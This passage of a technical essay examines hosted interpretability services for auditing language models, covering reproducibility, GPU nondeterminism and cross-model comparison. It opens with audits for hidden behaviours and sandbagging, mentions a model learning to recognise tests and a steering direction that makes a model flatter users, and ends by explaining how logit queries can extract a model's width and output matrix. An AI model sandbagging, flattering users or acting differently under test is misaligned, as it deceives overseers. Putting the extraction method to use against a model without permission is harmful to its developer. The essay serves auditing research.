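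The experiments give good evidence that an auditor who relies on a few hand-written prompts will miss a lot, and that a better supply of prompts often helps more than the current tools for reading activations. They are weaker evidence about which tool would be best at finding a fault that arose naturally, because the ranking changes with the behaviour and the training method. They also leave part of Casper and colleagues' argument untested, because neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging game used activation patching or used gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail.

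### Which audit methods can a hosted interface carry?

NDIF's 2024 design lets researchers read and change activations and train small add-ons on the server, which requires gradients. Such a service can therefore support most of the methods in the table for an open-weight model. A closed model's developer could offer the same operations but would have to decide which ones to allow.

Fine-tuning is the hardest method to offer on a shared model. An auditor can train an add-on without changing the shared weights, but the method that exposed Cedar also requires a full test after each round of training to find the round with the largest gain. This would occupy the model for a long time. The table also includes two methods that did well in the experiments without using the model's internals. "Raw tokens" means the operator lets users control the whole input, including the markers that separate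 the user's messages from the model's.

| Method | Reads activations | Changes activations | Needs gradients from the model | Changes weights or adds new ones | Can a hosted interface carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| SAE search | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if an SAE exists for the model |
| Steering | Usually, to find the direction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
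| Gradient-based search for inputs | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the operator allows backward passes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, through add-ons kept separate from the shared weights |
| Prefilling and text completion | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the operator accepts raw tokens |
| Training-data search | No | No | No | No | No, unless the developer also provides the data |

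## Can a result obtained through a shared service be reproduced?

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour through a hosted interface should expect somebody to check the finding. The checker could send the same request to the same service and compare the numbers. She could repeat the experiment on another host, with different machines and perhaps different software. Or she could test the conclusion with another method. In the Louvre experiment, for example, she could erase the information about the building at the sixth layer instead of replacing it, and see whether the model still answers "Paris".

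Researchers use the terms "replication" and "reproduction" inconsistently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses "replication" for an exact repeat and "reproduction" for a repeat under varied conditions. Some other fields use the words the other way round.

A result can be reproduced exactly and still support the wrong conclusion. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Repeating either study exactly would presumably have produced the same numbers and left the contradiction in place.

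### What has to stay the same

A rerun tests the original result only if nothing important has changed since.

| What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise | What NDIF or Neuronpedia exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | New weights under an old name give different activations | Both identify a model by name. The names in their examples don't include a revision |
| Tokenizer | One extra token at the start shifts every position, so a patch hits the wrong word | NNsight gives the researcher's script access to the tokenizer |
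| Precision and quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) | Every activation changes slightly | NDIF's "lie" example specifies neither |
| Software versions | The same code may run differently or not at all | Both operators publish their code, but a rerun also needs the version the server used |
| Random seed | The model writes different text when it samples tokens | Neuronpedia's steering tool has a seed setting |
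| SAE version | The same index number refers to another feature | Neuronpedia includes the SAE's name in each feature's address |
| Explanation model | The same feature gets another label | Neuronpedia names the model and the method |

Hugging Face gives every revision of a model's files its own code, so someone who downloads a model can state exactly which weights she used. Users of a hosted interface depend on the operator for this information. Quantisation is hard to detect, because a server can store weights in one byte each and still return activations as 16-bit numbers. If Prakash and colleagues hadn't reported that they ran Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight, somebody repeating their experiment at two bytes wouldn't know why the activations differed.

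Software changes can make a result hard to reproduce even if the researcher kept everything. In NDIF's 2024 design, she could save the intervention graph as a file and track its versions, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recommend. NNsight has since switched to running captured Python code, so an old file may need an old version of NNsight and a server that still accepts that version's requests.

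Neuronpedia labels feature 82294 of an SAE for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B "references to API endpoints and related programming elements". The feature's page records that GPT-4o mini wrote the label using a method that pairs tokens with activations. The page also gives the number and length of the texts and has a field for the dataset. But GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so nobody will be able to generate the label the same way after OpenAI withdraws the model. Visitors can also request new explanations, so a paper that cites a label should quote it in full.

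### Why the order of a sum matters

Even when all these items stay the same, the numbers can change because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of the steps then matters:

*(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0*

*(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1*

In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the rounding is coarser, so 256 + 1 gives 256. GPUs usually reduce the error by keeping running totals in 32 bits and rounding to 16 at the end.

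A language model adds numbers constantly, because each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. Suppose one of these sums has only four terms, 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. The exact total is 2. A GPU using 32-bit arithmetic can get three different answers, depending on how it divides the work between its cores:

| How the GPU adds the terms | Result |
|---|---|
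| One core adds them from left to right | 1 |
| One core adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the GPU combines the totals | 0 |
| One core adds the two large terms, another adds the two 1s, and the GPU combines the totals | 2 |

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains how other people's requests affect the way a GPU divides up its sums. A server usually processes several requests together as a batch. If the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their totals. A researcher who sends the same prompt at busy and quiet times may therefore get different numbers, even though no information passes between her request and anyone else's.

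In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first by itself and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference is so large because the example adds very large terms that nearly cancel, which real models don't usually do to this extent.

Attention adds another complication because it sums over the earlier tokens in the prompt, and some software groups the terms differently when it has kept some of those tokens from an earlier request. Suppose the software adds in blocks of 32 tokens and the prompt has 128. Processing the whole prompt at once takes four blocks. If the software has kept the first 80 tokens, it may handle them separately from the 48 new ones, which takes three blocks plus two.

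According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations in an ordinary run of a language model don't add results in the order that the GPU's cores finish. For instance, the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The lab therefore rejects a more common explanation for the variation, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. That explanation does hold for some backward passes, which compute gradients. A widely used method for the backward pass through attention adds results as they arrive, and a version that avoids this needs 40% more computation. Gradient-based estimates of which patches matter can therefore vary between runs even if the batch never changes.

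Sharding, which spreads a model over several GPUs, also changes the order of addition. Each GPU may add only its own share of the products before the system combines the totals. A host with four GPUs would group the terms differently from a host with eight. Thinking Machines Lab didn't examine sums across GPUs, but it notes that the same principles apply. It also warns that a different type of GPU or version of PyTorch may change the result. Two hosts can therefore produce slightly different results even if both run the right model correctly.

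### 80 answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the model always chose the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. It still produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The two continuations presumably had almost the same logit, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. After that, the model was continuing different texts, so the answers could differ even more.

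The company's solution is to divide each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. For attention, it fixes the length of the pieces rather than their number, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of sometimes splitting into four of 250. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the server slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. An operator could offer the slower mode as an option for final results, so exploration stays fast. The experiment shows that one installation can give identical answers every time, but not that two hosts with different hardware would give the same answers.

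How much variation a researcher can tolerate depends on what she measures. In the Louvre experiment, a small change in the logits won't affect the conclusion as long as the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" is large, so a rerun only needs to match within a stated tolerance. An SAE feature just below its activation threshold is more fragile, because rounding can switch it on. Long generated texts are the most fragile, as the Feynman test shows. A study that counts how often a steered model lies should run each prompt several times and report the spread. Fixing the seed doesn't help much, because it controls the random draw but not the rounding in the logits.

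NDIF's 2024 design runs requests one after another, so other users' prompts don't affect the batch size. The planned parallel version would let those prompts affect results through the batch size, unless it also split every sum in a fixed way. On Neuronpedia, a saved link to a steering result shows the text stored from the first run, which preserves the evidence but doesn't test whether the result can be reproduced.

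### Evaluating a model that may change during the test

An outsider testing a model through a company's interface may also not know whether it is still the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists practical obstacles for evaluators. Some providers replace a model with a quantised or weaker one when demand is high, without telling users. A developer may update the model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. New settings, such as those for reasoning, can break assumptions that were safe before. Evaluators have limited means of checking for any of these changes.

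Suppose a model answers 70% of the first half of a test correctly, and the provider then switches to a weaker model that answers 60% of the second half correctly. The evaluator reports a score of 65%, which doesn't accurately measure either model.

Other obstacles make it hard to finish even one run. Some interface faults appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours, requests to very large models can time out, and low request limits slow everything down. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days, so they may have no time for a second run. Later researchers also struggle to repeat the work because many evaluations depend on unpublished prompts, specialist judgement or undocumented settings.

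Brundage and colleagues rely partly on their own experience where they found no published sources, and they don't estimate how often each obstacle occurs. Several work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know about these problems, but such organisations also benefit from better access.

They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, which requires a way to detect the change. They mention stampr-AI, an early project that monitors interfaces for changes in a model's "fingerprint". A simple fingerprint would be a set of fixed prompts that the evaluator sends every day. One different answer wouldn't prove that the model had changed, since the unchanged Qwen model gave 80 different answers. The evaluator would have to compare how often each answer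 appears, and collect her baseline at both busy and quiet times, because load also affects the answers.

Access to activations should allow a better fingerprint. An evaluator could save the activation vector for a fixed prompt and measure its distance from the vector the service returns each day. Rounding should change the vector only slightly, while new weights would usually change it much more. For an open-weight model, she can also compare the service's vector with one from a downloaded copy. For a closed model, she has only her own earlier measurements, so she can detect a change but can't check which model the service was running at the start.

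### What survives when a service closes

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present shared infrastructure as a way to make research easier to repeat. Researchers usually write an experiment and the code that runs the model as one program, so another group has to recreate the whole set-up, which is difficult for a model spread over many GPUs. On NDIF, researchers can store and share the experiment separately from the code that runs the model. NDIF keeps one shared copy of each model, so two groups that use it at the same time are using the same weights, prepared in the same way. The server's code is public, and the eDIF pilot showed that another university can install it, although the pilot had interruptions.

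But if everyone depends on one copy, any change the operator makes affects every study at once. The operator can also shut down the service, as Goodfire did with Ember. Ember had changed before it closed. By April 2025, Goodfire had added a note to the launch announcement to say that Ember had grown into a platform for many kinds of AI model and that the announcement described an early use.

Ember's users could still save much of their work because Goodfire had also released the SAEs. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released them 18 days after Ember's launch, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Both Llama models are open-weight, so a researcher can download a model and its SAE and compute the same features on her own machine.

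Researchers need more than these files to repeat a particular result. At the launch, Goodfire described a classifier that judged the mood of financial news with 75% accuracy, using three features labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". To check this figure now, a researcher would need the features' index numbers, the texts and the classifier's settings. Goodfire published a notebook with the details, but the researcher would have to rewrite any code in it that called Ember. Goodfire's steering scores also depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which graded the answers from 0 to 10. If Anthropic withdraws that model, researchers won't be able to repeat the grading, even with the released SAEs.

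Neuronpedia has better protection against closure, because researchers can host their own copy and the engine that runs the models is also open source. But the download page described in Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* covers only some SAEs. The operator is gradually adding others and says it can usually export a requested one within 48 hours. A researcher who relies on an SAE missing from the page should request it before publishing, because it may not be possible to get it after the service closes.

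None of these remedies works for a closed model. If the developer retires it, a stored experiment and the server's code are of little use without the weights. The developer would have to keep the old version available, at least to people who need to check published findings.

### Reviewing a finding after publication

Even a perfect archive helps only if somebody uses it. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing interpretability findings after publication. It would collect replications, failed attempts, small corrections and partial results that rarely become papers. In their example, a researcher on the forum LessWrong applied a stricter test to a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 Small identifies who receives something in a sentence. The test recovered only a fraction of the original effect, which someone who read only the original paper would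 not know.

The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If a later experiment disproved an assumption, the platform would lower the confidence rating of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. AI agents would help trace the links and rerun code, and humans would check their work. Over time, reviewers would turn useful checks into guidelines, such as training an SAE several times to see whether the same features appear, since different random seeds can produce different ones.

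Rerunning a study can miss problems with what it measured. Suppose a study claims to have found the components that make a model label a patient's symptoms as urgent. Auditors use the same model version, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code and test set, and they reproduce the main plots. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they measure the logit for "urgent" minus the logit for "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect.

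Suppose, for example, that "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a logit of 1, and a third, irrelevant answer has a logit of 2. The softmax function gives "urgent" a probability of 21%. If a patch only lowers the irrelevant answer's logit to 0, that probability rises to 42%. A rerun would reproduce this rise every time, but the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" are still equal, so the patch hasn't made either more likely than the other.

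Lan and colleagues answer several objections to their proposed guidelines. One is that guidelines are unnecessary if a method such as steering works in practice. They reply that someone still has to define "works" and check that the tests resemble real use. Other objections are that standards would discourage new methods, or that some judgements are too subjective to standardise. They propose keeping the guidelines minimal and reporting uncertainty where a check isn't possible. Critics could also say that the field is too young or changes too quickly. Lan and colleagues think that general techniques such as activation patching will last, and that the literature will be harder to organise if everyone waits.

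These answers are reasonable, but getting researchers to participate is a bigger problem, because checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews, similar to a programmer's record on GitHub, but they acknowledge that they have no users yet and haven't tested the idea. They also expect exhaustive checks to be too expensive for the largest models. A hosted interface could reduce that cost for open-weight models by letting reviewers rerun experiments without their own GPUs. For closed models, outside reviewers would need the developer's permission.

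### A minimum record

Researchers can make their results easier to check without waiting for such a platform. A paper that uses a hosted interface should include at least the following information, shown here for the Louvre experiment.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Request | The complete script, both prompts, their tokens, and the layer and position of the patch |
| Model | Its full name, the revision codes for the weights and tokenizer, the precision and any quantisation |
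| Service | The operator, the dates, the client and server versions, and the type and number of GPUs |
| Sampling | The temperature and seed, or a note that the script only reads logits |
| Features and labels, if used | The SAE's name and version, the feature's index, the label in full, and the model and method that wrote it |
| Grading, if used | The exact version of any model that graded answers, and its instructions |
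| Raw results | The logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with and without the patch, and the saved Colosseum vector |
| Variation | The range of results from several runs at different times |
| Independent check | A repeat on another host or a downloaded copy, or the reason there wasn't one |

The researcher can supply most of the details needed to reproduce a result, but only the operator knows some facts about the model and the server. The paper should state which details come from the operator and which the researcher verified. If a company won't reveal the precision of a closed model, for example, the paper should say so.

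The saved vector takes only about 8 KB. If a later rerun gives a different answer, a researcher can compare her own Colosseum vector with the published one. A large difference means something changed in the Colosseum run, before the patch. If the vectors match closely, she should look for the cause in the Louvre run.

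## Can two models be compared through the same interface?

After running the Louvre experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher might ask whether Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of similar size, represents buildings in the same way. A common interface lets her run one script on both models, with the same prompts and hardware, but it doesn't show which numbers in Qwen correspond to which numbers in Llama.

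### One script for many models

Developers name the parts of their models differently. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so an NNsight script written for one fails on the other. The library TransformerLens avoids this by reimplementing each architecture, which takes work for every new model and can slightly change the computed values. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the parts but still runs the original code. A researcher can then use `model.layers_output[5]` to get the output of layer 5 in more than 50 model variants.

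nnterp also hides differences in format. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's model library, Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple containing one. Taking the first item of a tuple gives the whole array, but taking the first item of the array gives only the first prompt in the batch. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp tests each model when it loads, for instance by checking the shapes of the activations and whether an intervention changes the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get through.

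Running nnterp on NDIF's servers was still a plan in November 2025. The 2026 abstract *NDIF* lists nnterp as one of the project's three core tools.

### Why neuron 7 in one model isn't neuron 7 in another

Suppose a residual stream had only two numbers, and somebody rotated every vector in it by 45 degrees.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector *a* | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Vector *b* | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
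| Length of *b* | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Angle between *a* and *b* | 45° | 45° |
| First number in *b* | 1 | 0 |

The lengths and the angle stay the same even though the individual numbers change. A researcher who compared only the first number in *b* would wrongly conclude that the second model had lost something.

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that such a rotation can leave a transformer's outputs unchanged. Let *Q* be the rotation matrix. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream also applies *Q*, the stream holds *Qx* instead of *x*. Every matrix *W* that reads from the stream then has to undo the rotation:

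*(W Qᵀ)(Q x) = W x*

For example, a neuron that reads *a* with weights (2, 1) gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The rotated weights are (0.71, 2.12), and the neuron gets 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71, which is again 2. *ARO* (2026) points out that all parts of the model have to use the same rotation, including the embeddings at the start and the matrix that produces the logits.

The proof also depends on how the model rescales vectors between layers. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length, and rotation doesn't affect length. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, so those factors first have to move into the next weight matrix, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, so most rotations would change the result.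 *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by rewriting the model with RMSNorm and moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices.

Neurons inside an MLP can't generally be rotated without changing the output, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. But they can be reordered, along with their weights, so neuron 394 from the "lie" example needn't correspond to neuron 394 in Qwen. Separately trained models also differ in what they have learned, and often in width, so no rotation or reordering will match them exactly.

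### Comparing arrangements instead of coordinates

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let *X* have one row for each input and one column for each activation in the first model, and let *Y* do the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average,

*CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)*

where *‖M‖* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, as *POUR* (2025) shows.

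| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Colosseum | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | −1 |
| Prado | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Big Ben | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |

Model B is a rotated copy of A, so their CKA is 1. Model C has one activation and doesn't distinguish the last two buildings. For A and C, *YᵀX* = (2, 0), and their CKA is 4 / (2.83 × 2) = 0.71.

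Four inputs are too few for a value of 0.71 to establish strong agreement. If the researcher shuffles C's rows so that they no longer match the right buildings, a third of the possible orders still give 0.71, and the rest give 0.35.

Larger studies have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, which grows roughly with the ratio of activations to inputs. Wider models therefore look more alike. Many studies also report only the best-matching pair of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B have 32 × 126 = 4,032 pairs, while two copies of GPT-2 Small have 144.

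Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs many times, repeat the entire analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and count how often the shuffled inputs score at least as high as the real ones. They used it to re-examine the claim that models converge on one shared representation as they grow. The convergence found with CKA and similar measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

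Corrected versions of CKA help, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and recommends a related distance that has one. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) used a debiased version because adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised the standard score.

A few very large activations can also distort the CKA score. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with Google's FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.81–0.82 for untrained copies with random weights and only 0.013–0.015 for the trained models. The share of nearest neighbours in common was higher for the trained models (0.18–0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05–0.06), as expected. This is a small study by one person,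 with 24 pairs of words or concepts, and the small number of inputs probably also inflated the untrained CKA score.

Even a reliable similarity score wouldn't show that one model can use another's activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) notes that rotating a model's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at 1, but the model's later layers were trained on the original coordinates. Cárdenas Piepereit tested such transfer by training a small network to translate activations between models. For three pairs of models, the translated activations could be matched to the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting them into the second model as it generated text moved the text towards the right question in only one pair, in 7 of 30 trials compared with none in the control. Both attempts with Mistral-7B as the second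 model failed completely.

### One dictionary for two models

CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't show which concepts two models share. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, is an SAE that reads both models at once. Leaving out biases, it computes

*h = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B)*, then *x̂_A = D_A h* and *x̂_B = D_B h*

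Here *x_A* and *x_B* are the two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has the same strength in both models but a separate direction in each, so the models' coordinates needn't match. Researchers usually classify a feature as exclusive to one model if its direction has near-zero length in the other.

That classification can be an artefact of training. The original crosscoder penalises the length of each direction. Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the first model, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. Including the feature adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.08² = 0.0064. Training will therefore drop the feature's direction for the first model, and the feature will look exclusive to the second.

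Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed their tests of whether they really were. In some cases, the base model had the same concept, but the crosscoder had built it from other features. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising length, largely avoided these errors.

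Crosscoders also tend to miss real differences. A feature that both models share reduces the error for both, so when the crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, training favours shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated things.

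In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B on 100 million pairs of activations, after aligning the two models' tokens. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The shared features could also be used to convert directions between models, and a direction that made Llama flatter its users did the same in Qwen after conversion.

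They recommend using the method to find leads, because most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, the American one in four, and some narrower features in only two or three. "Exclusive" also describes how a model represents something, so Llama may be able to state the party's positions accurately without having a matching direction for them.

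The dictionary explained about 82% of the variation in the activations, so it would miss differences in the rest. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) reached about 87% for two small models with different architectures. Barez and colleagues consider faithfulness a concern for all comparisons that use such dictionaries.

### A model and its fine-tuned version

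Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them little, so the coordinates stay roughly the same. A researcher can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's:

*δ = h_tuned − h_original*

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Across 33 model organisms, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as prompt-only agents at identifying the general aim of the training. But adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the signal, so the method may do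 much worse on ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

Crosscoders have trouble even with the apparently easier comparison between a model and its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that prioritizes directions changed by fine-tuning. It worked on 10 model organisms but performed only as well as methods that don't use SAEs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that each natural language autoencoder is trained for one model, but a comparison also needs it to describe the fine-tuned version's activations.

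*Diff Mining* (2026) needs only logits. It subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's over many texts and ranks the tokens whose logits increased most. An operator could support this without exposing any activations.

All these methods need both versions of the model. Developers of open-weight models often publish both, although a hosted service may load only one. For a closed model, outsiders again depend on the developer for access, while the developer can make the comparison itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used such a comparison to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training.

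### What can go wrong on a hosted service

A researcher who compares two feature pages is also comparing two SAEs. If one SAE is larger, its features will tend to be narrower. Two SAEs of equal size may still divide the same concept differently if one was trained on web pages and the other on chats.

Layer numbers don't correspond across models either. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but only about an eighth of the way through the 405B model. Comparing layers at the same relative depth is a better start, but the larger model might still identify the building at an earlier or later relative depth.

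The effect of a given steering strength depends on the size of a model's activations. Neuronpedia's dinosaur example uses a strength of 44. If the steering direction has length 1, that is 22% of the length of a residual-stream vector of length 200, but only 4.4% of one of length 1,000. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in Gemma's chat version than in its base version, so the same setting can differ in relative strength even between models in one family. A researcher can set the strength as a percentage of the average vector length, or search for the highest strength at which the text stays coherent, as the narrow fine-tuning study did.

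The operator's choice of models also limits what researchers can conclude. Neuronpedia has MLP neurons for 10 models and attention heads for 37, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody has processed that model. Hosted models can also be related. eDIF's two larger models were retrained Llamas, so comparing one with Llama would compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a second Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weak independent confirmation. Closed models are missing from such comparisons unless their developers take part.

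### Testing whether two models share a feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B share a feature for museums. She could proceed as follows.

1. She writes down the claim before looking at any features. Here it is that each model, about halfway through, has a direction that is active on text about museums and makes the model more likely to write about them.
2. She collects 2,000 passages. Half are about museums, and the rest are near misses, such as theatres, libraries and hotels in Paris. Both models get the same plain text. She records each feature's highest activity in each passage, so the tokens don't have to line up.
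3. She trains an SAE for each model with the same size, sparsity and training text, and repeats this with two more random seeds.
4. She uses 1,000 passages to find the two features whose activity matches best. With 32,768 features in each SAE, there are more than a billion pairs, and some will match by luck. She therefore measures the correlation again on the other 1,000 passages and compares it with 999 shuffles. If no shuffle does as well, *p* = 1/1,000. She also shuffles the museum passages only among themselves, to test whether the features agree on more than the general topic.
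5. She steers each model with its own feature at 5%, 10% and 20% of the average vector length, using random directions as a control. She then removes the feature while the models read about museums, and checks whether they get worse at predicting the next word.
6. She fits a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's on text that never mentions museums. She converts Llama's museum direction with this map and steers Qwen with the result.

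The first two models are small enough to download. Doing so makes sense for step 3 because 100 million of Llama's activation vectors, at 2 bytes a number, take up 819 GB, about 50 times as much as the model itself. For the 405B model, she would need the operator to train the SAE on the server.

| Result | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| Only the activity matches | Both models have features that detect similar text |
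| Steering and removal also have similar effects | Both models use the features in similar ways |
| The converted direction also works in Qwen | A linear map can translate this representation from Llama to Qwen |
| The match appears with only one seed | The match may come from the SAE training |
| She finds no match | These SAEs have no matching pair, but Qwen may still represent museums in another way |

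## Could the interface be used to copy a model or weaken its safeguards?

A developer that let outsiders run the museum test on its closed model would have to send them information about the model's internals. It would want to know whether someone could use that information to rebuild the model (model extraction), and whether interventions could stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

### What a collection of logits reveals

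In its last step, a transformer multiplies the final vector *h* by a matrix *W* to get the logits:

*z = W h*

*W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in *h*. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. All 128,256 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

Suppose a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and a vector *h* of two numbers, and the rows of *W* were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

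| *h* | Logits |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4, 4) |
| (5, −1) | (5, −1, 4) |

The third logit is always the sum of the first two. Someone who saw only the logits could notice this and conclude that the model computes them from two numbers.

The same reasoning works for any width *d*, the length of *h*. Put many logit vectors side by side in a matrix *Q*, and the matching vectors *h* in a matrix *H*. Then

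*Q = W H*, so *rank(Q) ≤ d*

The rank is the number of columns that aren't combinations of earlier columns. It normally grows with each new logit vector until it reaches *d*, so the point where it stops growing reveals the width. Rounding errors in real logits blur this limit, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, looked for the point where additional directions suddenly contribute almost nothing. They got within 1 of the official width for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

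The logits also reveal most of what there is to know about *W*, but not *W* itself. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)*

A model with the matrix *WG* and vectors altered to match would produce exactly the same logits, so an outsider can't tell which version the model uses. Rotating a residual stream leaves the outputs unchanged for the same reason.

### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

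Commercial interfaces generally didn't return full logits. Some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full logits by combining the two. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
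|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from the unknown *G*. The researchers didn't run the second stage on the other models because they wanted to protect those models' weights.

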